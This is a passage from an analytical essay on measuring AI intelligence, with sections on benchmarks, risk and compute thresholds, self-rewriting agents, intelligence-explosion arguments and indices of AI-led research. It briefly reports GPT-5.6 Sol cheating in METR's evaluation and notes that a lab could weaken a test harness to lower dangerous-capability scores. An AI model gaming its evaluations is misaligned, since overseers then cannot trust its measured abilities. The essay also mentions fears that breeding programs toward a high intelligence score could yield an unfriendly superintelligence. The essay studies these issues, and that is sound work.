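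A defender of the measure could reply that an agent that has learned to succeed across all computable environments is intelligent, however it learned. That is true under the ideal definition, but a real test uses a limited sample of mostly short programs, and nobody has shown that success there carries over to anything else. As with any other benchmark, a developer can raise an agent's score on the test without making it more capable in general.

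ARC-AGI-3 relies on secrecy instead. Its designers kept 110 of its 135 games private and deliberately made them different from the public ones. ARC Prize noted one contestant's report that results on the public games were a poor guide to the leaderboard, which the designers presumably intended.

The designers also use program length to check that their games are new. They compare the shortest program they can find that solves two games with the shortest they can find for each game separately. If the separate programs have 300 and 500 lines, and a single program of 400 lines or fewer solves both games, the two are probably too similar. This is a practical use of the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity. But people still have to invent the games, keep them secret and replace them when they no longer work as tests. They also choose the games partly by who can play them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026)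 describes the aim of every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI", so human ability is again the standard of comparison.

### Thresholds for danger and for computing power

Companies and governments also use measurements to decide when a model needs extra precautions, mostly without a general score. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement separately. In each area, a model counts as "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm substantially easier, and as "Critical" if it could open new ones.

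Separate thresholds make sense because a system can be dangerous without being generally intelligent. A program that could only find weaknesses in banking software would score close to zero on Legg and Hutter's measure because, like Deep Blue, it could do only one thing. A high general score wouldn't identify the danger either. Someone deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know whether it can help a novice make a pathogen, which can't be determined from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

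Thresholds for specific dangers still depend on valid tests, and they reverse the usual incentive. A company wants a high score on a leaderboard, but if it wants to release a model quickly, it has a reason to prefer a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. It could get a low score without falsifying results by choosing a weak harness. If ARC-AGI-3 were such a test, OpenAI could have reported anything from 17.5 to 99.9 per cent for the same model. A threshold therefore has to specify the harness and the effort as well as the score.

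The European Union's AI Act uses a cruder proxy. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates this as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to 3.6 × 10²⁵, well over the line. One with 100 billion parameters and the same text comes to 0.9 × 10²⁵, just under it. The developer of a model over the line can argue that it poses no such risk, and the European Commission can designate models below it on other grounds, including benchmark results and the number of users.

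Training compute is an attractive measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and nobody has to agree on what intelligence is. It is also on a ratio scale. But it is a poor guide to ability and getting worse, because better methods achieve the same results with less training. It also doesn't account for what happens after training. For example, all twelve of Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from a model with the same training compute. A developer can also stay below a compute threshold by training slightly less, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

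A perfect intelligence score would fix some of these faults, but it would still leave out what a system tries to do. In Legg and Hutter's measure, goals come from outside the agent, so two agents with the same score could behave very differently once nobody was setting the rewards. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's evaluation was a reason to be cautious about trusting the model, however METR scored it. Regulators would need a separate measure of such behaviour. Desai and colleagues found that safety tests agree only weakly with one another, which suggests that researchers have not yet settled what that measure should cover.

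## Is a measure needed to build something as intelligent as oneself?

There is a good argument that a species needs an intelligence test to build its equal, though Hernández-Orallo and Dowe never claimed this. Hardly anybody expects to design such a system correctly at the first attempt. Builders will have to try many designs, keep the better ones and change them again, which they can't do unless they can tell which designs are better.

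Suppose a design comes down to 100 yes-or-no choices, each with one right answer. If builders learn only whether the whole design works, they face 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and trying a billion of them a second would take about 40 trillion years. If a score shows how many choices are right, they can change one choice at a time, keep each change that raises the score, and finish after about 100 trials. A score can therefore make an otherwise infeasible search easy, but this one counts right choices, and builders can use it without knowing whether it measures intelligence.

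### Rewriting by proof

The most rigorous version of such a search is the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gives the program two parts at the start. One deals with the environment, using any ordinary learning method, and the other searches for proofs. The program also contains axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which puts a number on how well things are going to turn out. A typical utility function is the expected total reward from the present moment t to the end of the machine's life at T:

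u = expected value of (r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T))

The searcher goes through pairs of candidate programs and possible proofs, looking for a proof that switching to the candidate now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds one, the machine runs the candidate, which may replace all the existing code, including the proof searcher. The utility of leaving the code as it is accounts for the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so a small gain that blocked a much larger one would fail the test.

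The machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove to be one. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, and a real machine would also run out of time on many provable ones. Schmidhuber isn't worried, because he thinks humans can't do much with unproven improvements either. But engineers routinely adopt unproven improvements after testing them.

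A Gödel machine needs a utility function, but it doesn't need a definition of intelligence. A later survey, *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), describes the goal as "an arbitrary user-defined utility function". The user could choose the Legg–Hutter measure, or deduct points whenever a robot bumps into something. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) adds that proving an improvement relative to a stated utility is different from proving that the agent can now do a task it couldn't do before.

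### Rewriting by benchmark score

Most changes to a modern AI system cannot be proven worthwhile. A new testing tool, for example, may help a coding program in one setup and hinder it in another. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore test changes instead of requiring proof. Their system starts with one coding agent, which is a language model plus the software that lets it read, write and run code. The system rewrites only this software and leaves the model unchanged.

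In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. It favours versions with high scores and few children, but every version has some chance of being picked. The parent studies the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code to produce a child. The system tests the child on the benchmark and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

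The best version scored 50 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, up from 20 per cent for the original agent, and 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, up from 14.2 per cent. Some of the new features were simple, such as editing part of a file instead of replacing the whole file, or making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. The gains also carried over to another model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent.

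The selection score was far from perfect. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the best version had reached 38 per cent, but nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared on the full benchmark. SWE-bench Verified also contains the faulty problems that OpenAI later found. Still, the score only had to separate better versions of one program from worse ones, and it was accurate enough for that.

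The measure was not enough by itself, as two comparison runs with the same benchmarks showed. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon tapered off. When each version built only on the latest one, without an archive, a single bad change held back everything that followed. Even in the successful SWE-bench run, two of the best version's ancestors scored lower than their own parents, so a system that kept only the top scorer would have discarded them.

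Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at coding is also better at improving itself, since rewriting itself is a coding task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. For each version that self-improving systems produced, they compared the score used to choose parents with the best result that any of the version's descendants achieved. They included SICA, another system that rewrites its own code, and their own Huxley–Gödel Machine, which judges a version by its descendants. The table shows the correlations, which give more weight to versions that had taken more tests.

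| System | Parents chosen mainly by | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | Own score | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Own score | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley–Gödel Machine | Pooled results of the whole family | 0.78 | 0.63 |

A correlation of 0.29 means that a version's score accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in how good its descendants become. The Huxley–Gödel Machine improves on this prediction by adding up the tests passed and failed by a version and all its descendants. Suppose each version takes 20 tests. Version A passes 12 and its two children pass 8 and 7, while version B passes 9 and its children pass 12 and 13. A's family has passed 27 tests out of 60 and B's has passed 34, so the machine is more likely to create new versions from B, although A has the higher score.

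The advantage is less certain than it appears in the table. Without the weighting, the machine's correlation on SWE-bench falls to 0.51, not far above SICA's 0.44. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, its best agent solved 56.7 per cent and the Darwin machine's best solved 53.3 per cent, a difference of two tasks. The machine used less than half the Darwin machine's computing time, but partly because it can test some versions while it rewrites others.

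Even a perfect intelligence score would directly show only which version of an AI system is best, not which version to build on. Wang and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, perfect knowledge of how good a version's descendants will become is enough to reproduce a Gödel machine. In their system, "good" means success on coding tasks, so the theorem doesn't need a measure of intelligence.

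More systems of this kind followed in 2026. The Darwin machine used a fixed procedure, written by people, to turn an agent's logs into instructions for the next change. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets the system edit that procedure too and extends the method beyond coding. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits this approach with gains in several domains. Dream-RSI leaves the coding agent unchanged and replays earlier searches to improve the strategy for exploring new designs. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) improves coding agents by what its subtitle calls "comparative evolution".

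### Breeding for intelligence itself

The blogger Peter McCluskey heard Shane Legg present an early version of the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, a test that samples random programs as environments. In *Quantifying Artificial Intelligence* (2010), McCluskey welcomed it as a way to plot the best AI program of each year against some smart humans and estimate when the programs would catch up. But he feared that people would use the test as a fitness function for genetic programming, which breeds programs by keeping the highest scorers and varying them. He thought that with enough computing power this would probably produce a superhuman intelligence that was almost certainly unfriendly to humans, though he was confident that nobody had enough yet.

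Breeding intelligent agents by testing them would take a great deal of computation. If a full test of one agent takes a billion rounds, testing 1,000 agents in each of 1,000 generations would take 10¹⁵ rounds, or about 32 years at a million rounds a second. A breeder could cut most of that time by testing weak agents only briefly, as the Darwin machine does, or by using many computers. The greater doubt is whether the winners would be intelligent or, as Goodhart's law suggests, merely good at the short programs that dominate the score.

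McCluskey worries that a universal measure might be enough to build a superhuman system. If he is right, such a measure would be powerful and perhaps dangerous, but this would not show that builders need one.

### Evolution, parents and copies

Natural selection produced human intelligence without measuring it. Organisms that left more surviving offspring became more common, and greater intelligence evidently helped our ancestors do that in their circumstances. In many other lineages it didn't help, and bacteria still thrive without it. So a process can produce intelligence using a signal, in this case reproductive success, that usually reflects other traits.

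Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues that human-level AI is possible because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and people who can plan should be able to do it much faster. He acknowledges that evolution may have needed enormous luck or a history too complicated to reproduce. These objections also limit what evolution shows about whether a measure is needed. It shows that a crude signal can be enough given billions of years and a planet full of organisms, but not that it would be enough for a company with a ten-year budget. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, is more hopeful. He argues that an ordinary search should have stalled at single-celled life. Because evolution didn't, he concludes that it must have some technique that keeps the search manageable as organisms become more complex, and that programmers might be able to copy it.

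"Build" has to exclude ordinary reproduction here, presumably because parents don't design their children. Parents regularly produce children as intelligent as themselves without testing them, so if reproduction counted as building, no measure would be needed. But humans would then have reached the singularity, as Hernández-Orallo and Dowe define it, in prehistory. Chimpanzees would have reached it too, although Hall remarks that they will never create even a chimpanzee-level AI.

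Chalmers makes a related distinction between methods that people can easily extend to produce more intelligent systems and methods that they can't. He puts human reproduction in the second group, since having better sex doesn't make the babies geniuses. Brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a particular brain, also belongs there, because making the copy more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent than the original.

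Emulating a person's brain would be a way to build something as intelligent as that person, and it would require a measure of similarity rather than of intelligence. Engineers would check whether the simulated neurons fired like the real ones and whether the copy behaved like the original. If the match was close enough, they would have built the person's equal without measuring the intelligence of either. Nobody can emulate a human brain yet, but the possibility is enough to refute the claim that building an equal always requires an intelligence measure.

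### Language models and compression

The companies that built today's leading AI systems began with a signal that doesn't mention intelligence. They trained language models to predict text. At each point the model gives every possible next token a probability p. The penalty depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

penalty = −log₂ p

The penalty is 1 bit if the model gave the right token a probability of 1/2, and 10 bits if the probability was 1/1,024. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty. Companies then train the model on other signals, such as people's ratings of its answers and whether its programs run correctly.

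Defenders of a universal measure can reply that predicting text is closer to measuring intelligence than it looks. Any predictor can serve as a compressor, because arithmetic coding can store a text in almost exactly as many bits as the model's total penalty, so a better predictor makes a smaller file. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe build on earlier "compression tests" and connect intelligence with prediction and compression. On this view, the companies may have been using a rough measure of intelligence without calling it one.

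In 2024, Yuzhen Huang and colleagues compared about 30 public language models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. The fewer bits per character a model needed to compress fresh text, the higher it scored, with a correlation of around −0.95 in each area. Models with more training tend to improve at both, so the correlation doesn't prove that better compression causes higher scores, but it does suggest that better compression was a good sign that a model was becoming more capable.

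The penalty can guide training very well, but it indicates almost nothing about whether a model is as intelligent as a person. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues asked people to predict the next token and found them consistently worse than even a small version of GPT-3. If that task measured intelligence on a common scale, language models would have passed humans years before they could reliably do much office work.

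The reply also uses the word "measure" too broadly. If every signal that turns out to rise with intelligence counts as a measure of it, then the number of surviving offspring counts too, at least among our ancestors. The claim that builders need a measure would then be true only because any successful search must have followed some signal that led to success.

### Chalmers's argument without intelligence

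Good's idea of an intelligence explosion seems to need a measure more than parity does, since it depends on each machine being more intelligent than the one before. Chalmers divides the argument into three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is, there will soon be AI far beyond that, by at least as much as the most intelligent human is beyond a mouse.

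All three premises hold only if no war, shortage of resources, decision to stop or similar obstacle prevents people or machines from using their abilities. Chalmers supports the first premise with arguments from brain emulation and evolution. He supports the second by arguing that people will probably build the first human-level AI with a method they can extend, or will soon find such a method with that AI's help.

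The third premise depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. But if the gain halves each generation, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level.

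Chalmers admits that changing the scale can break the argument. Suppose humans score 100 and the next three generations of machines score 200, 400 and 800. Replacing each score x with 200x / (x + 100) leaves humans at 100 and puts the machines at about 133, 160 and 178. The order is the same, but no machine will ever score twice as high as a human. He therefore restricts the argument to scales that fit our intuitive sense of what counts as far more intelligent.

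He then removes intelligence from the argument altogether. All he needs is some capacity G, such as programming ability, that helps a system create others with more of it. Let G′(x) be the highest level of G that system x can give to something it creates. Chalmers calls G self-amplifying if two conditions hold. We must be able to create a system with more G than we have, and whenever one system in the resulting line has more G than another,

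G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

Suppose our G is 100 and the best system we can create has a G of 110. That system has 1.1 times our G, so it must be able to create a system with at least 1.1 times the G of the best we can create, or at least 121. The next generation reaches at least 133, and so on. If large enough increases in G also increase some other capacity H that we care about, such as scientific reasoning, H will explode too.

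This version doesn't need a definition of intelligence, but it still needs an order, meaning a fact about whether each machine has more G than its creator. If a machine writes better compilers but worse databases than its creator, "more programming ability" means nothing until someone specifies how to combine the two skills. The inequality also compares ratios, so it requires more than a ranking. But the order has to hold only along one line of machines, not across all possible minds. Chalmers also allows it to hold for just one type of system and a limited number of generations.

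Moreover, the order only has to exist. An explosion in programming ability would happen whether or not anyone had measured that ability. The machines would need some way to choose between designs for their successors, but Chalmers includes that in their ability to create successors.

The argument is weakest in its assumption that some capacity amplifies itself. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that the growth assumptions of Chalmers and others lack enough support. Wang and colleagues found that better coding agents were only slightly more likely to have good descendants, which is a small reason for doubt. But those agents all used the same unchanging models and differed little from one another, which makes a weak correlation more likely. A machine much better at programming than any human might still be much better at designing its successor.

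### Why a lone builder's child may score lower

Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, proves that if an idealised machine working alone creates a child it fully trusts, the child is less intelligent than its parent on one measure. The measure uses ordinals, which continue past all the finite numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) to ω, the first infinite ordinal, then ω + 1 and beyond.

Alexander represents ordinals with programs that print programs. A program that prints nothing stands for 0, one that prints that program stands for 1, and one that prints the program for 1 stands for 2. A program that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on without end stands for ω. In general, a program qualifies if everything it prints also qualifies, and it stands for the smallest ordinal larger than all those its outputs stand for. A machine's intelligence is the smallest ordinal larger than every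 one for which it knows a qualifying program. Reaching larger ordinals requires new ideas, because repeating the same method soon stops being enough.

Now suppose machine X creates machine Y, knows Y's code and knows that Y is truthful, meaning that everything Y knows is true. The proof has three steps:

1. X writes a program P that prints whatever Y would list if someone told it to list qualifying programs forever. X doesn't have to run Y to do this, because it can simply copy Y's code into P.
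2. Since Y is truthful, everything P prints qualifies, so P qualifies too, and X knows this.
3. P stands for an ordinal larger than all those on Y's list, which is exactly Y's intelligence. X's intelligence must be larger than the ordinal of any program that X knows to qualify, so it is larger than Y's.

A descending series of ordinals always ends. The first step down from ω might lead to a million, but at most a million steps then remain. A line of machines, each created in this way by the one before, must therefore end. Alexander compares this with the Knight–Darwin law, the biological principle that no line of organisms can reproduce forever with only one parent in each generation.

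Alexander's machines can avoid the limit in the same way as the organisms. If two machines each write half of Y's code and keep it secret from each other, neither knows all of the code, and the proof no longer applies. In an earlier version of the paper, *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), Alexander concluded only that an intelligence explosion is not inevitable.

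The argument depends mainly on the assumption that X knows Y to be truthful. A machine that knows its own code can print an exact copy of itself, and the copy is obviously its equal. Alexander replies that the machine can't know that the copy is truthful, because it would then know the same about itself, which a version of Gödel's theorem rules out. So the theorem allows a machine to build its equal, but not an equal that it knows to be truthful.

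The other assumptions are also far from real engineering. The machines know every logical consequence of what they know, which no person or computer does. The builders of a language model have its complete code, but they also have good evidence that some of what it has learned is false. The measure covers only mathematical knowledge, and Alexander doesn't claim it is the one true measure of intelligence. He points out that a child could be faster and better at solving problems than its parent and still score lower. A Gödel machine could also gain utility with each rewrite while losing mathematical knowledge. Whether a builder has produced its equal can therefore depend on which measure is used, even if the builder never used one.

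### Slope and altitude

To build something as intelligent as themselves, AI developers need a way to tell which of two similar designs is better. It doesn't have to show how much better, apply to chimpanzees or put people and machines on one scale. A climber in thick fog can similarly reach the top of a hill by always stepping where the ground rises, without knowing her altitude, and she may well climb higher than the hill across the valley without realising it. Developers can also change how they compare designs along the way, as companies do when they move from predicting text to solving programming problems.

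A poor signal can lead builders to improve the wrong abilities. If they select only for coding, they may end up with a system that is good at coding and little else. This risk is the best remaining argument for a broader measure. Text prediction largely avoided this problem because people write about nearly everything, but its breadth came from human writing, not from a sum over all computable environments. For builders, a universal measure would be one signal among several, and probably an expensive one. It would be more useful for finding out how intelligent a system already is.

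## How would anyone know that parity had been reached?

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe define the singularity as the point where a species can build a system as intelligent as itself, but a species isn't a single mind. "Itself" could mean an ordinary person, the best expert in each field, or everybody working together. A machine that matched an ordinary adult probably couldn't build another like itself, since ordinary adults can't build AI systems. A machine that matched the best expert in each field would be more capable than anyone who has ever lived, because nobody is the best mathematician, surgeon and negotiator at once.

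The word "species" best fits the whole civilisation, because no individual builds an AI system alone. Building one takes a company's engineers, the factories that make its chips and several generations of mathematicians. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe allow for this in a footnote, which says that testers can evaluate a group, a society or a swarm as well as an individual. But testers would then also have to decide how many copies of the machine take part. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. Comparing one of them with one engineer is a different test from comparing all of them with the engineering profession.

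The side with more members would not necessarily win that contest. Hutter remarks that ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, but that nobody knows whether intelligence keeps increasing as groups grow without limit. He also sees no clear link between the number of people making a decision and how intelligent it is.

### How uneven ability moves the date

Suppose each year's machines are better than the last, and they overtake people in these (invented) years:

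| Ability | Overtake the average adult | Overtake the best expert |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2022 | 2027 |
| Programming | 2023 | 2029 |
| Judging people | 2028 | 2041 |
| Learning a new job | 2033 | 2046 |

Parity arrives in 2023 if machines have to match the average adult on two of the four abilities, in 2033 if they have to match the average adult on all four, and in 2046 if they have to match the best experts on all four. People could agree on every number in the table and still disagree by 23 years about when parity arrives. The table gives no date for matching a civilisation, because machines that equal each expert separately may not be able to work together as experts do.

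Hernández-Orallo and Dowe predicted this unevenness, writing that machines would reach human level on some factors sooner than on others. On the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reports a widespread feeling that artificial general intelligence requires something like human performance on "most" abilities. But "most" doesn't specify which abilities a machine may lack, and it would be odd to call a machine our equal if it could do everything except learn a new job. A universal measure would produce a single date from the table, but that date would depend on how much weight the measure gave each ability.

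### Watching who does the building

Some people would rather ignore scores and watch whether AI builds the next AI. If humans are intelligent enough to build their equal, that equal should be able to do the same. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, which The Decoder describes as an AI system designing its own successor without human help. Anthropic said in June 2026 that this had not happened yet.

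In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of how far AI had taken over its AI research and development. The index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement in a task) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1 per cent for March, so nearly all of the rise came in five months.

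Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal records, and had its own models rate the work. If a newer model gave the same work higher ratings than an older one did, the index would rise even if nothing else had changed.

The index also measures the share of work that AI leads, which can grow without AI replacing anyone. Suppose a laboratory has 100 tasks and AI leads one of them. The staff then give AI 34 routine experiments that nobody would otherwise have run. AI now leads 35 tasks out of 134, or 26 per cent, but people still lead the same 99 tasks. Anthropic's real figure probably includes much work that people used to do, but the percentage alone doesn't show how much.

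Counting output has similar problems. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that Anthropic's engineers each submit about five times as many code changes as they did six months earlier, but the researchers noted that more code isn't necessarily better. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* adds that the agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a human to answer, decide or approve something.

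### From work done to speed

More work doesn't necessarily mean faster progress either. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit the speed of the whole. If a project needs eight days of programming and two days of review, and AI makes the programming 12 times as fast, the project still takes about 2.7 days, which is less than four times as fast as before. Even instant programming would make it only five times as fast.

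The figure of 12 comes from informal polls of Anthropic's staff, The Indian Express reports. Users of the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers and partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. In May, METR (2026) had made a similar complaint about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing the sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

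In September Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling in the speed of its own development. In its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 that month, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In November METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the pace at roughly twice that of March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in another recent Anthropic document because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had now apparently crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

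METR's estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the result varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

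METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to AI. On the central estimate of 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. This is good evidence that AI has become very useful to its developers, but computers were useful to chip designers for decades without being their equals. METR found that people at Anthropic mainly use AI as an assistant. METR also cautioned, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

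### Interns and rejected papers

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. This is better evidence of ability than a share of work, because each task has to succeed. But the definition leaves people to choose what to investigate, which is a large part of research. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

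Outside judges provide a better check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original work rejected both results. Repeating one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two cases are very few, and both companies have since released stronger models. Still, the study assessed the quality of the work separately from the share the agents did, which was nearly all of it, while the company figures combine the two.

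An AI that built its successor without help might still not have reached parity. It might be good at designing AI and poor at everything else, much as Deep Blue could only play chess. A machine could also equal most people without being able to build anything like itself, since most people can't. Checking whether an AI can build its successor is therefore a poor test of parity with a person, but a good way to look for the start of an intelligence explosion. Chalmers's argument for an explosion requires only some capacity that amplifies itself, and the ability to build AI is the obvious candidate.

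### Testing beyond the human level

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that would still work after the singularity, when the Turing test's comparison of machines with people would no longer help. But human examiners might be unable to write hard enough questions or recognise good answers. Hutter doubts that people could follow events at all. If a society of simulated minds ran faster and faster, people outside could record it and replay it in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. A very intelligent society might also compress its messages so well that they looked like random noise. Hutter thinks people would see that something was speeding up but would eventually be unable to recognise any further gain in intelligence.

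Examiners can avoid some of this by computing a question's difficulty instead of judging it, as the C-test does for letter series, so that the scale doesn't stop where human ability does. But the rating may measure the wrong kind of difficulty. The length of a game's description, for example, indicates how hard it is to work out the rules rather than how hard it is to win. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that the rules of Go are simpler and easier to learn than those of chess, yet Go is extremely hard to play well.

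Another approach is to set tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can check the answer, 83 × 97, in a minute. With much larger numbers, an examiner could check an answer that no human could have found. But such tasks suit today's AI unusually well. Ord observes that much recent progress came from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and that performance may level off where no such check exists. A test of only checkable tasks could therefore place machines far above humans even if the machines were still worse than humans at everything else.

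Unsolved problems can test whether a system goes beyond what people have already worked out, because the examiners don't know the answers either. FrontierMath Tier 4 couldn't test this because its problems had known solutions. Its successor, FrontierMath Erdős, has 68 open problems, and GPT-6 Astra's score of 3 per cent corresponds to about two of them.

Those two successes are limited evidence of parity, because the set contains only problems that people had failed to solve. The human score therefore started at zero, and any success would put the machine ahead. The comparison leaves out the many Erdős problems that mathematicians had already solved. Some of the others may also have stayed open because few people had seriously tried them. A fairer comparison would take all the problems open on a certain date and count how many people solved and how many machines solved over the next year,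 with a record of the time and money spent. The result would cover only mathematics, but it would come closer than most tests to comparing a machine with a whole profession.

### When an explosion is only a change of scale

People might also hope to recognise the singularity by the shape of a graph, with progress curving steeply upwards. But the shape depends on the scale, as it does for the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ord's example is chess, where players have Elo ratings. Every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, leaving draws aside. Suppose the best program gains 400 points a year and always plays an opponent rated 2,000:

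| Year | Elo rating | Odds of beating the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 2,400 | 10 to 1 |
| 2 | 2,800 | 100 to 1 |
| 3 | 3,200 | 1,000 to 1 |

The ratings form a straight line and the odds grow exponentially, although both columns describe the same games. In general, if a quantity A grows exponentially, its logarithm grows by the same amount each year:

A = A₀ · e^(kt), so ln A = ln A₀ + kt

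Hutter shows that changing the scale can make a finite measure of intelligence infinite. Suppose the best possible chess player has an intelligence I of 1, and the best program at time t has an intelligence of t, so that it improves steadily and reaches perfection at time 1. If intelligence is measured as 1/(1 − I) instead, the program scores 2 when t is 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 1,000 at 0.999, and its score goes to infinity as t approaches 1. The order of the players is the same on both scales. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, because a program at 0.999 is only slightly worse than a perfect one. But he allows that among nearly perfect agents a tiny advantage might decide who survives or who holds power, as a split second can decide a race.

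Ord borrows a distinction from physics to describe such cases. Equations for a black hole published in 1916 contained an infinity at its edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it came only from their choice of coordinates. Something similar can happen when we measure a program by the average number of tasks it does per mistake. A program that gets 99 per cent of its tasks right averages 100 tasks per mistake. At 99.9 per cent it averages 1,000, and at 99.99 per cent it averages 10,000. If it stopped making mistakes, that number would be infinite, but its success rate would only have reached 100 per cent. Ord thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like this. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at one kind of computer work but might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

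Some claims remain true when the scale changes. If a quantity goes to infinity by a certain date, its logarithm does too. People who use those two scales will therefore agree on whether such a date exists, but they may disagree about whether growth before then was faster than exponential.

A more useful sign would be a shortening of what Ord calls the generation time, the time AI takes to produce the next improved AI. Observers could track it using dates alone, without an intelligence scale. If every generation takes at least three months, at most 40 generations fit into ten years, and 40 finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. Growth to infinity in a finite time requires generations that keep getting shorter, such as 12 months, then 6, then 3, which never add up to more than 24 months however long the series continues. Ord doubts that generation times can approach zero, because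 designing better training takes months and replacing the machines that make advanced chips takes decades. Even short generations would not show that each new system was more intelligent than the last.

### A metric for the singularity's arrival

In *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (2019), Lara, Lizcano and colleagues claim to offer the first objective metric of how close the singularity is. They chose nine traits, including learning, creativity, reasoning and the initiative to find interesting problems, and seven milestones in AI, such as Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov and Watson's win on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* They give each trait a starting probability of 50 per cent, then raise it for every relevant milestone using Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

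For example, Lara and colleagues raise the probability of "holism", the ability to combine simpler kinds of intelligence into a higher one, from 75 to 92.3 per cent because of AlphaGo's victory at Go. That raises the odds from 3:1 to 12:1, so they must have judged the victory four times as likely if machines can have this trait as if they can't. They offer no data for that factor. Bayes' theorem is sound, but the numbers they put into it are opinions, which the metric was supposed to replace.

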